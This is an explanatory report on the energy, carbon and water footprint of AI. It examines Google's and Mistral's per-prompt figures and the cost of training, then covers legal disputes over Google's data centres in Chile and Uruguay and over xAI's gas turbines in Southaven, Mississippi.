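Google claims that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. It attributes a 23-fold fall to better models and a further 1.4-fold fall to keeping machines busier. That would put the median prompt at about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than twice de Vries-Gao's estimate for ChatGPT.

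Suppose a chatbot uses a small model that takes 0.3 Wh per prompt and a large one that takes 8 Wh. In the first year the large model answers 60% of prompts, so the median is 8 Wh. In the second year it answers 40%, and the median drops to 0.3 Wh. The median falls 27-fold even though neither model has become more efficient. The average falls by only 31%, from 4.9 to 3.4 Wh.

These numbers are invented, and Google did make real improvements. But it also lists smaller models among the reasons for the 33-fold fall. It has not published how prompts divide between models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from a shift in traffic. Shaolei Ren, a University of California researcher whose water estimates Google cited, also criticised the lack of detail about the median, according to Windows Central.

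The figure covers text only. MIT Technology Review's *In a first, Google has released data* notes that generating images or video can take much more energy.

### The carbon and water objections

Ren and de Vries-Gao argued that Google should have used location-based emissions. Google's location-based figure for 2024 was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the median prompt would emit about 0.09 grams including hardware, almost three times the published figure.

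Google reports a 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt, partly because its market-based carbon intensity fell from 135 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based carbon intensity fell only from 366 to 345 grams, and using it would make the reported fall about 35-fold.

Google counted only the water its data centres consume on site, not the water consumed by power plants. But it compared its result with earlier estimates of up to 50 millilitres per prompt, which it described as orders of magnitude higher. The 50-millilitre estimate came from a paper about GPT-3 that Ren co-wrote, and it included water consumed by power plants. Ren called the comparison misleading, according to The Verge.

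Ren is right that the comparison is unfair, but indirect water use probably explains little of the gap. Gas power consumes about 0.6 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, counting the whole supply chain. That would add 0.14 millilitres to Google's prompt, bringing it to about 0.4. Hydropower can add much more, because water evaporates from reservoirs. But a 0.24 Wh prompt would reach 50 millilitres only at more than 200 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. Most of the gap must come from the energy GPT-3 was assumed to need.

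Google disputed the critics' higher water figure, according to ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI*. Google told The Verge that it was open to submitting the paper for peer review but declined to answer other questions on the record. Masley defended Google against The Verge's report in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*.

Researchers have not yet agreed on how to count the water data centers use. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviewed 31 studies and found that differences in study design alone could change an estimate for the United States about 24-fold.

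### Why Mistral's figures are higher

A month before Google's paper, the French company Mistral AI published a life-cycle study of its model Large 2. It worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French environment agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the results. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives 1.14 grams of emissions and 45 millilitres of water for a reply of 400 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), or about 300 English words.

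| | Google | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | Reply of 400 tokens |
| Emissions | 0.03 grams | 1.14 grams |
| Water | 0.26 millilitres | 45 millilitres |
| Electricity emissions | Market-based | Location-based |
| Making the hardware | Counted for emissions | Counted |
| Water beyond the site | Not counted | Counted |

Mistral's emissions per prompt are 38 times Google's, and its water use is about 170 times Google's. Using location-based emissions for Google reduces the carbon gap to about 12 times. Differences in reply length and model size probably explain much of the rest. Mistral found that a model's footprint is roughly proportional to its size, and Google's median prompt may go to a small model. Google also designs its own chips and has enough traffic to keep them in heavy use.

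Neither per-reply figure includes training. Mistral reported a total of 20,400 tonnes of emissions and 281 million litres of water for Large 2 up to January 2025. It describes this total both as the footprint of training and as the result after 18 months of use, so the split is unclear. About 18 billion replies, at 1.14 grams each, would emit 20,400 tonnes. According to TechSpot, training and use together made up 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water.

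Mistral calls the study a first approximation. Nobody has published a reliable inventory of what it takes to make an AI chip, so the company had to estimate the impact of making the chips, which is a significant share of the total.

### A billion prompts a day

Google's figures can be scaled up to a billion prompts a day for a year:

- **Electricity.** 0.24 Wh × 1 billion × 365 is 87.6 billion Wh, or 0.088 TWh. A 10-megawatt data centre running all year would use the same amount.
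- **Share of the total.** All data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, so the prompts would take 0.018% of it.
- **Emissions.** The prompts would emit about 12,000 tonnes on Google's method, or 34,000 with location-based electricity.
- **Water.** They would use 95 million litres on site.

Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a higher estimate in the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. They assumed 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, at 1 Wh each. That comes to about 3.6 TWh a year, still less than 1% of data centre consumption.

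Many data centres do no AI work, so a fairer comparison is with the AI-focused ones, which used 155 TWh in 2025. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, calculates that the 10 billion queries would account for about 2% of this and asks what used the other 98%. The 155 TWh figure comes from server shipments and the servers' power draw, not from adding up queries. To use all of it, 10 billion daily queries would have to average 42 Wh each, 175 times Google's median.

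### What else uses the electricity

AI companies do not publish how they divide their computing, but *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. It puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later.

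If that capacity averaged 1.2 gigawatts and ran all year, it used about 10.5 TWh, including about 5 TWh for inference. ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per prompt, they would use 0.3 TWh a year, around 6% of the energy used for inference. This calculation is rough because some of the capacity was surely idle, but it suggests that most of OpenAI's inference energy was used for tasks heavier than ordinary chat, or that Altman's average was too low.

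OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that the total was probably under half even with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation for the missing electricity is AI that people use without asking for it, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising, content moderation and translation. Businesses also run AI in office software, drug research and financial modelling.

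### Tasks that need far more energy

The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task is falling tenfold a year. Spencer and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed for a given level of language ability halves about every eight months, and estimate that leading chips do 30% to 40% more work per watt each year. Together, these gains would cut energy per task only about fourfold a year. The rest of the fall presumably comes from smaller models and better use of the machines.

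According to the IEA, a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and a video hundreds to thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution. The agency's estimates for text and agents cover only the energy the chips use.

| Task | Energy used by the chips | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer from a medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh | 1 |
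| Text answer from a large model | 0.31 Wh | 6 times |
| Agent task, without reasoning | 1.14 Wh | 23 times |
| Text answer, with reasoning | 7.6 Wh | 150 times |
| Agent task, with reasoning | 50 Wh | 1,000 times |

A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. All the rows except the second use the same model, so the differences among them come from how much text it reads and writes. If energy efficiency improved tenfold each year, the task in the last row would take three years to use as little energy as the one in the first row does now.

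These are rough figures. The text results come from a benchmark that makes models easy to compare but is not meant to show how efficiently a company would run them. The IEA estimated the agent rows by assuming four to six calls to the model. The Microsoft researchers, who assumed efficient large-scale operation, put the increase for long reasoning and agent queries at more than tenfold, which is much smaller than the increase in the table.

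The amount of energy that reasoning adds varies between tests. Fortune (2025) reported that 40 open models used 30 times as much energy on average with reasoning as without it. But *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), which measured models on new Nvidia chips, found that extended thinking produced only 21% to 75% more tokens per problem and hardly changed the energy per token. Reasoning adds the most energy when a model would otherwise have given a short answer.

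Agents use extra energy in two ways. They read far more text, because each step adds to what the model must read. Agents have raised the length of the median prompt from about 1,000 tokens to 68,000, according to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026). They also leave chips idle while they run commands or tests. In the Nvidia experiment, an agent running its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. A commercial service can fill those gaps with other users' requests, so the increase should be smaller in practice.

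Energy use also depends on the model. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares models that scored above 80% on a mathematics competition. The chips running them used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, suggests measuring energy per successful task, because energy per token can miss the other steps an agent takes. It also notes that researchers have barely studied the energy use of agents.

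Ritchie estimates that someone who gives an AI agent 24 tasks a day would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, after doubling the IEA's 50 Wh per task to cover the rest of the data centre. That is about one tumble dryer cycle, or 7% of the average American's electricity use. A hundred ordinary chatbot questions would use about 0.03 kilowatt-hours.

### Training a frontier model

The most detailed public estimate for a recent leading model is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run used 310 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.31 TWh, as follows:

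1. xAI used Nvidia H100 chips for about 246 million chip-hours. At their maximum of 700 watts, they would use 172 million kilowatt-hours.
2. Chips in training usually draw about three-quarters of their maximum, which lowers the figure to 129 million.
3. Other equipment in the servers and network roughly doubles it, to 262 million.
4. Cooling and power distribution add 20%, which gives about 315 million, close to Epoch AI's rounded result.

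The site relied on gas power, so the run emitted about 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Epoch AI also estimated that it used 750 million litres of water, based on average rates for data centres and gas power, not readings from the site. The chip-hours are the weakest part of the estimate because they rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

The training run used as much electricity as a billion of Google's median prompts a day would use in three and a half years, but only 0.2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Companies use much more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on final training runs. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the final run made up less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt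 to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

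## Water and public participation: Google's data centre plans in Santiago, Chile

In February 2020 Chilean officials gave Google permission to build a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, and to cool it with up to 169 litres of groundwater a second. The aquifer was so depleted that the state had stopped granting new rights to its water. After residents sued, Google proposed air cooling in 2022, and in 2024 it abandoned the permit. The authorities never formally consulted the residents, because the residents' request for consultation arrived one working day late.

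### The permit

Google applied through a company called Inversiones y Servicios Dataluna. The filing described a $200 million project on 23 hectares with a working life of 28 years, according to BNamericas' *Google plans second datacenter for Chile*. Chile's environmental assessment agency, the Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental, accepted the filing for review in July 2019.

Chilean law lists the kinds of project that need an environmental assessment. Data centres were not on the list, but the Cerrillos project needed an assessment because of its high-voltage power connection. Google filed a declaration, a short form of assessment in which the developer must show that the project will have no significant effects. A full impact study would have taken longer and automatically required public consultation.

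Google had bought existing groundwater rights and obtained permission to move them to three wells on the site. According to the ruling by the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court that later heard the case, the state's water authority asked for more evidence in August and November 2019. On 31 January 2020 it objected that Google's model left out the aquifer's recharge. The authority could not rule out that the predicted 60-centimetre fall in the water level was a significant impact, and it said Google had not shown that a full study was unnecessary.

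The assessment agency asked the water authority to clarify, and on 7 February the authority changed its position. Chile charges a fee for leaving water rights unused, and the authority found no record of the previous owners paying it since 2007. It inferred that they had been pumping the water. If so, the data centre's pumping would replace theirs, and the aquifer would be no worse off. The authority admitted that it had no field data to confirm this and that the company's hydrological information was deficient. It asked for monthly monitoring of the wells.

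A regional commission approved the project on 24 February. It backed three projects worth $461 million in 50 minutes that day, according to La Tercera's *Google Chile*.

### How much water 169 litres a second is

At the permitted maximum, the site would have drawn 14.6 million litres of water a day. That is 183 litres for each of the 80,000 people of Cerrillos, roughly what a person uses at home in a day. García Domínguez (2025), in *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos*, repeats a claim that the site's daily draw equals a whole year of the population's household demand, which is wrong by a factor of about 365.

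Google would probably have used much less than the maximum. Its existing data centre near Santiago uses just over 100 million gallons a year, or about 12 litres a second, according to TIME's *Tania Rodriguez*. García Domínguez quotes an activist who puts that site's water rights at 50 litres a second. Evaporating the full 169 litres a second would remove about 400 megawatts of heat, and a $200 million data centre would probably produce only a few tens of megawatts. But the permit would have lasted for decades, and Google could have expanded, so the authorities were right to ask about the maximum.

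### The campaign and the lawsuit

Residents formed a group called Mosacat to oppose the project. It organised a non-binding local vote in which, according to its supporters, a large majority rejected the data centre. García Domínguez gives no date or vote count.

The agency refused the residents' request for a formal consultation because it was late (Diario Oficial, *Notifica resolución que resuelve proceso de participación ciudadana*, 2019). The official gazette published the application on 1 August 2019, and people then had ten working days to request a consultation. The deadline was Friday 16 August, but 377 people filed on Monday 19 August.

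In April 2020 residents asked the agency to annul the permit. It refused in October, and they went to court in November. The municipality of Cerrillos brought its own case. The court dismissed the residents' claim because of a defect in their lawyer's authorisation, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. The environmental court then declined to suspend the permit during the case, because it saw no imminent and irreparable harm.

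The parties paused the case in December 2021. On 16 February 2022 Google asked the assessment agency whether it could replace the cooling towers with air-cooled chillers, which would need no groundwater. The agency answered in June that the change did not require a new assessment. The municipality and 13 of the 14 residents then withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos (Google data center) v. Evaluation Commission*. Claudia Fuentes Lizama, who had filed the late request for a consultation, continued the case alone.

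Google argued that her claim about water no longer mattered, since it did not plan to use any. The court disagreed because the agency's answer had not altered the 2020 permit. If the court had dropped the case, Google would still have held a permit for a water-cooled data centre.

On 26 February 2024 the court found that the authorities had not properly ruled out significant harm to the aquifer. It said the water authority had contradicted itself by stating in 2019 that owning water rights did not excuse a company from assessing its impact, then relying in 2020 on the past use of those rights. The assessment agency had argued that the rules for approving a project did not cover climate change. The judges accepted that no specific rule required a climate analysis. But they held that, after more than a decade of drought in Chile, the authorities should assess such a vulnerable aquifer under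 the worst conditions, including the effects of climate change.

The court annulled part of the permit and told the agency to reopen the assessment and consider climate change "if appropriate", bearing in mind that the cooling might change. It suspended the rest of the permit, so Google could not build without further approval.

Google responded that it had already applied to use air cooling, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chile partially reverses Google data center permit over water use concerns*. In September 2024 it announced an overhaul of the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chile* (2024). Knobloch's *Potential environmental impact* reports that Google would drop the 2020 application and start again with a different cooling system. This left the court-ordered reassessment with no project to assess. The mayor of Cerrillos opposed the new version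 too, according to the local paper La Batalla. The site still appears to be empty. Baxtel, an industry directory, lists it as land held for future development, though this is weak evidence.

### Cooling with water or with electricity

In evaporative cooling, warm water from the building falls through a tower while fans draw air past it. Some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. In dry cooling, fans blow outside air over sealed pipes, and no water evaporates. This removes heat less effectively than evaporation, so on warm days the site's chillers use more electricity.

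Two measures describe the trade-off: power usage effectiveness (PUE) and the water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing. The table compares the two designs for a site whose computers use 100 million kWh a year, an average of about 11 megawatts. The inputs are illustrative and assume that evaporative cooling takes 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, power plants consume 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour they generate, and the grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

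| | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Electricity for the whole site | 120 million kWh | 135 million kWh |
| Water consumed on site | 180 million litres | Almost none |
| Water consumed by power plants | 132 million litres | 149 million litres |
| Total water consumed | 312 million litres | 149 million litres |
| Emissions | 48,000 tonnes | 54,000 tonnes |

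Dry cooling halves total water use in this example and removes nearly all the local use, but it adds 15 million kWh of electricity use and 6,000 tonnes of emissions. Saving a thousand litres this way takes 83 kWh, more than 20 times the electricity needed to desalinate the same amount of seawater. Dry cooling therefore makes most sense where local water is scarce and electricity is clean.

Generating the extra electricity for dry cooling also uses water, so total water use would rise if the power plants consumed more than 12 litres per kilowatt-hour. Only hydropower is likely to reach that level, and only under some rules for counting its water use. The choice of rules matters even more for the global totals below.

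The trade-off may shrink for AI. Masanet explains that chips that can run on liquid at 45°C can shed their heat through dry coolers, without chillers, in outside air of up to about 40°C. Most places stay below that temperature, though some deserts exceed it on their hottest days. The term "closed loop" can mislead buyers, because some closed loops still shed their heat through an evaporating spray.

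Operators can also combine the two. Microsoft planned to evaporate water at a data centre in Quilicura, another district of Santiago, only when the air was above 29.4°C. According to a campaign group that García Domínguez quotes, Microsoft expected to do this on about 25 days a year, using over 610,000 litres a day. That is about 15 million litres a year, roughly one day's use at the Cerrillos maximum. But those would be the hottest days, when households and farms also need the most water.

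### What the residents' rights were worth

Procedural environmental rights cover information, participation and access to a court. In Cerrillos, people could read the application, but the public notice named Dataluna, not Google, and Google would not confirm the project to BNamericas. The most important missing fact was whether the previous owners of the water rights were using them. Nobody had measured this, so requests to the authorities could not have produced the answer.

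Public participation was the weakest part of the process. Under the short form of assessment, residents who wanted a consultation had to find the notice and gather at least ten directly affected people, or two registered organisations, within ten working days. Even then, the agency could decide whether to hold the consultation, which would last 20 days. Residents had an automatic right to be heard only under the longer form, and the developer made the first choice of form. The Escazú Agreement, which guarantees participation in the region, was not yet in force.

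The court could annul the permit, order a new assessment and stop construction. But the ruling came more than three years after the claim, and the court did not make the agency pay Fuentes Lizama's costs. It also did not order air cooling, which Google had proposed two years earlier. The timing of that proposal suggests that the lawsuit put pressure on Google, though public opposition and the cost of delay may have mattered as much.

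### The lawsuit in Uruguay

Residents of Cerrillos at least knew how much water the data centre could take. In Uruguay, a researcher at the Universidad de la República had to go to court to find out. Mantilla and Camacho (2026), in *Contribution to the Special Rapporteur on Climate Change*, describe the case on behalf of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group:

1. The researcher asked the environment ministry how much water and energy a planned data centre in Canelones, near Montevideo, would use. The developer was Eleanor Applications, a Google subsidiary.
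2. The ministry refused and called the figures an industrial secret.
3. The researcher and an environmental lawyer sued. The judge gave the ministry 15 working days to release the information.
4. The ministry appealed, arguing that the right to information is not absolute and that a mention of water does not entitle anyone to the data.
5. In March 2023 the appeal court upheld the order, relying partly on the Escazú Agreement. It held that the right to environmental information, especially about water, overrides commercial secrecy.

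The ministry's figures showed that the data centre could use up to 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, about 88 litres a second. That year a drought drained Montevideo's freshwater reserves. Google then changed the project and its cooling system. Mantilla and Camacho attribute these changes to the controversy.

A right to information works only if somebody is required to collect the information. In the Mexican state of Querétaro, the government exempts data centres in industrial parks from filing impact statements, which normally include water needs. Mantilla and Camacho report that officials there have not answered campaigners' requests for the figures.

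### Chile's rules since the ruling

The Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental, the assessment agency, published guidance on data centres in January 2026. The guidance covers their likely impacts and the conditions under which they need an assessment, according to the agency's public summary, *Criterio de Evaluación en el SEIA* (2026). The guidance binds projects that apply after its official publication, while those already under review may choose to follow it, according to Recordon, Barros and Wilson, in *Dirección Ejecutiva del SEA publica criterio de evaluación*.

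Guidance can't add data centres to the list in the law, so a project may still avoid assessment. According to a file from the Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental (2025), one data centre obtained its building permit without an assessment because it fitted none of the listed types. In May 2026 the developer of another data centre, at Alto Jahuel, was still asking the agency whether the project needed an assessment (Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental, 2026).

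The government also wants more data centres. MinCiencia, the science ministry, has issued a guide to help investors through the permit process. Mantilla and Camacho accuse Chile of weakening its environmental licensing. In February 2026 the Inter-American human rights system's rapporteur on economic, social and environmental rights urged states to consider pausing new approvals where there are serious, foreseeable risks to water or health.

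### How researchers arrive at a global total

In June 2026 the UN University's water institute (UNU-INWEH) estimated that the electricity used by data centres in 2030 will have a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres. Its press release, *UN Scientists* (2026), compares this with the basic domestic water needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. The headline attributes the water to AI, but the estimate covers all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

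The comparison implies about 20 litres per person per day, which is a bare minimum. By Masanet's figure of 522 litres per home per day, 9.3 trillion litres would cover a year's indoor use for about 49 million American homes. Neither comparison is quite fair, because homes return much of their water to the sewers, while the footprint is mostly water that evaporates.

Analysts usually estimate total water use with this formula:

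total water = computing electricity × on-site water per kWh + computing electricity × PUE × power-plant water per kWh

Masanet applied it to American data centres in 2030. The electricity figures come from a low and a high scenario by EPRI, the electricity research institute, and the other inputs are the lowest and highest values in the studies Masanet reviewed.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
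| Computing electricity | 295 TWh | 612 TWh |
| On-site water per kWh | 0.22 litres | 2.5 litres |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Power-plant water per kWh | 1.11 litres | 7.6 litres |
| Water consumed on site | 0.07 trillion litres | 1.5 trillion litres |
| Water consumed by power plants | 0.34 trillion litres | 8.1 trillion litres |
| Total | 0.4 trillion litres | 9.7 trillion litres |

The high case for the United States alone is larger than the UN University's figure for the whole world. Power plants, the least certain input, account for about 84% of the total in both columns.

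The UN University's figure of 9.3 trillion litres works out at 9.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. Its examples for a single AI image and a video give almost the same rate, so the institute seems to have multiplied electricity use by one average. Nearly all of the water would then be indirect. Most gas, coal and nuclear plants consume under 5 litres per kilowatt-hour, so an average near 10 probably includes a lot of evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, or water for bioenergy crops. The IEA projects consumption of about 1.2 trillion litres in 2030, roughly an eighth as much.

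Estimates of hydropower's water consumption depend heavily on how reservoir evaporation is counted. In American data that Masanet cites, attributing all of a reservoir's evaporation to electricity gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. Subtracting what would have evaporated before the dam existed, and dividing the rest among all the reservoir's uses, including irrigation and flood control, gives 4.3. In the earlier example, dry cooling would consume far more water in total than evaporative cooling at 84 litres per kilowatt-hour, but still less at 4.3.

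### Local shortages and the comparison with farming

The Cerrillos data centre would have used at most 5.3 billion litres of water a year, less than 0.1% of the UN University's global total. But all of it would have come from one aquifer, and the water authority expected the water level in neighbours' wells to fall. Residents therefore need to know the source of the water, the peak daily use and the condition of the supply, which a global total doesn't show.

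People who think the worry about water is exaggerated often point to farming, and they have a good case. Farms take about 70% of the fresh water withdrawn worldwide, roughly 2,800 trillion litres a year. The IEA estimates that data centres withdrew about 5.5 trillion litres in 2023, or 0.2% of the farm total. If farms consume about half of what they withdraw, even the UN University's figure for 2030 is under 1% of farm consumption. Locally, the Cerrillos maximum would irrigate about 530 hectares with a metre of water a year, and the amount Google's existing site uses would irrigate about 38.

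A region could therefore offset a data centre's water use by retiring a modest area of irrigated land. The water authority accepted a version of this argument in 2020, when it reasoned that Google would replace earlier users. The argument holds only if those users were in fact pumping water and then stop. Otherwise the data centre increases demand on an aquifer that is already overused, however little water it uses compared with the world's farms.

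## Air pollution and access to court: xAI's gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi

Between August and December 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI installed 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data centre about a mile away in Memphis, Tennessee. It had no air permit for them because the state regulator had agreed that it didn't need one, as the turbines sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. In April 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. In October a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile machines and that the Trump administration could not end the case. She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

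### Why a company builds its own gas plant

A developer with its own gas turbines can start without waiting years for a full grid connection or accepting a flexible one. The IEA tracks on-site gas projects for American data centres by satellite, and about a fifth of them have started clearing land or building. The agency estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

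xAI moved very fast. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), an executive emailed the regulator about the plan on 25 July 2025. Three turbines were on the site by 1 August, and aerial photographs showed 18 at the end of October.

The IEA calculates that a site generating its own power needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand, because turbines break down and the power use of AI chips swings quickly. The 27 Southaven turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts, so on this basis they could reliably supply about 290 to 380 megawatts on their own. If the IEA's 15 to 27 gigawatts also refers to capacity, it would meet 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand, or 8% to 19% of the average draw the agency expects from all data centres in 2030.

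The IEA also doubts that on-site gas is quicker for the industry as a whole. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up, so a developer that orders now may have to wait for turbines instead of a grid connection.

### What gas turbines emit

A gas turbine burns natural gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. If the 27 turbines ran at full output all year, they would emit about 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming about 550 grams per kilowatt-hour, a plausible rate for small turbines.

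The neighbours are more worried about the other gases. Nitrogen and oxygen from the air react in the hot flame to form nitrogen oxides. In sunlight these react with other gases to make ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and they also help form fine particles. The exhaust itself also contains some fine particles, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde.

Operators can reduce nitrogen oxides by injecting water, which cools the flame. A more effective method, selective catalytic reduction, mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The NAACP alleges that xAI fitted catalysts to only the 14 smallest turbines. The other 13, which provide 313 of the 495 megawatts, rely on water injection. The NAACP estimates that adding the best available controls to those 13 would cut their nitrogen oxides by about 90% or more.

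### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI had already powered a data centre this way. Its first, Colossus 1, stands beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood of Memphis. The NAACP counts 16 turbines there in August 2024 and 35 by the end of March 2025, with a capacity of 421 megawatts. It says the company applied for no air permits before building and starting the first 16. Residents held public meetings and wrote hundreds of letters and comments. An xAI subsidiary eventually obtained a permit for a different set of turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. (American reports use short tons of 907 kilograms.) At one of the meetings Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done there.

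Southaven is less than ten miles away. About 39% of its people are Black, as are more than half the people of neighbouring Horn Lake. Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the turbines are half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The turbines power Colossus 2, which runs xAI's chatbot, Grok.

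Mississippi's environmental regulator answered Mayo's email in four days. It agreed that the turbines were exempt if each stayed fixed to a portable unit, such as a flatbed trailer, and left within twelve months. xAI therefore didn't have to apply for a permit, so the public had no application to comment on.

The plant had 57 turbines by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) put the number at 69 in October.

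xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech also applied for a permit for a separate, permanent plant at the same address. The regulator granted it on 10 March 2026. The NAACP (2026) complained that officials had ignored public disapproval and calls to move the hearing. Emails that it later quoted in its lawsuit mention a "rush to get this permit finalized". But even a hurried permit came with a much stricter limit on pollution:

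| | The 27 turbines without a permit | The permanent plant |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines | 27 | 41 |
| Capacity | 495 megawatts | 1,200 megawatts |
| Most nitrogen oxides in a year | About 1,700 tons | 423 tons |
| Nitrogen oxides per megawatt | 3.4 tons | 0.35 tons |

The permanent plant may emit about a tenth as much per megawatt. It uses different turbine models, so the permit may not explain the whole difference.

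### What the NAACP claims

Under the Clean Air Act, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for the main air pollutants, and each state writes a plan to meet them. Once the EPA approves a state's plan, federal courts can enforce it. The NAACP can therefore ask a federal judge to reject the Mississippi regulator's reading of Mississippi's own plan. It makes three claims:

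1. xAI built and ran a stationary source of pollution without the state permits that the plan requires. The plan exempts mobile sources, but it has no exemption for temporary ones.
2. xAI needed a further permit because the plant could emit more than 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. To get one, a developer must use air modelling to show that the plant won't push pollution above the national limits, and must fit the best available controls. The public can comment on the application.
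3. The plant could emit 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, and the threshold for a major source of any one hazardous pollutant is 10. The NAACP says xAI didn't meet the federal standards on controls, testing, monitoring and reporting.

The NAACP wants the judge to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and proper pollution controls. It also seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury. One violation lasting a year would cost xAI at most about $45 million. xAI says a shutdown would cost it billions, so a shutdown order is a much bigger threat to the company than the penalties.

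### xAI's defence

xAI's main argument is that the turbines are mobile and therefore exempt, and that it relied on the regulator's letter saying so. The NAACP replies that a federal rule on turbines counts them as stationary unless they are self-propelled or meant to move while they work, even if they are mounted on a vehicle for portability. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026), the plaintiffs say each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is more than 100 feet long. The turbines also stand on concrete pads, and the chimneys on the smaller ones are as tall as a three-storey building.

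The company also argued that the NAACP cannot sue on behalf of its members and that states have the main responsibility for meeting federal air standards, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. It further argued that the part of the Act that lets private citizens sue polluters is unconstitutional because only the executive branch can enforce federal law.

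xAI addressed the pollution itself in an October brief to an appeal court, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The company called the turbines "truly temporary" and said that a state order sets a retirement date for each one and that it had already removed nearly a dozen.

### Why reports give both 1,700 and 5,000 tons

After the judge ruled on 30 October, news reports gave very different figures for the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) gave the NAACP's figure of about 1,700 tons a year, while Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gave more than 5,000. The higher figure also appears in Earthjustice's press release of 20 October, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

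The figures most likely differ because the plant had grown. The 1,700 tons covers the 27 turbines in the April complaint. Earthjustice doesn't give a turbine count with its higher figure, but dividing that figure by the 69 turbines Lin reported a day later gives similar emissions per turbine.

| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines | 27 | 69 |
| Nitrogen oxides a year | 1,700 tons | Over 5,000 tons |
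| Nitrogen oxides per turbine | 63 tons | 72 tons |
| Formaldehyde a year | 19 tons | Over 47 tons |
| Formaldehyde per turbine | 0.70 tons | 0.68 tons |
| Fine particles a year | 180 tons | Over 400 tons |
| Fine particles per turbine | 6.7 tons | 5.8 tons |

Both sets of figures come from the plaintiffs' side, and both describe potential emissions, which are the most a plant could release in a year. Tom's Hardware presented this maximum as actual pollution in its headline, which said the facility "allegedly emits" over 5,000 tons. Actual emissions are probably lower. On 31 October 2025, a thermal camera showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running. But by law, whether a plant needs a permit depends on its potential emissions, and even the lower figure is almost seven times the 250-ton threshold.

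### The evidence on health

The NAACP's health evidence mostly describes the general effects of these pollutants. Nitrogen dioxide irritates the airways, and long exposure may contribute to asthma. Ozone can make asthma attacks more frequent. Fine particles are linked to heart attacks and to early death in people with heart or lung disease, and formaldehyde causes cancer. These effects are well established, but they depend on the dose, and the complaint includes no estimate of how much pollution the turbines add to the air residents breathe.

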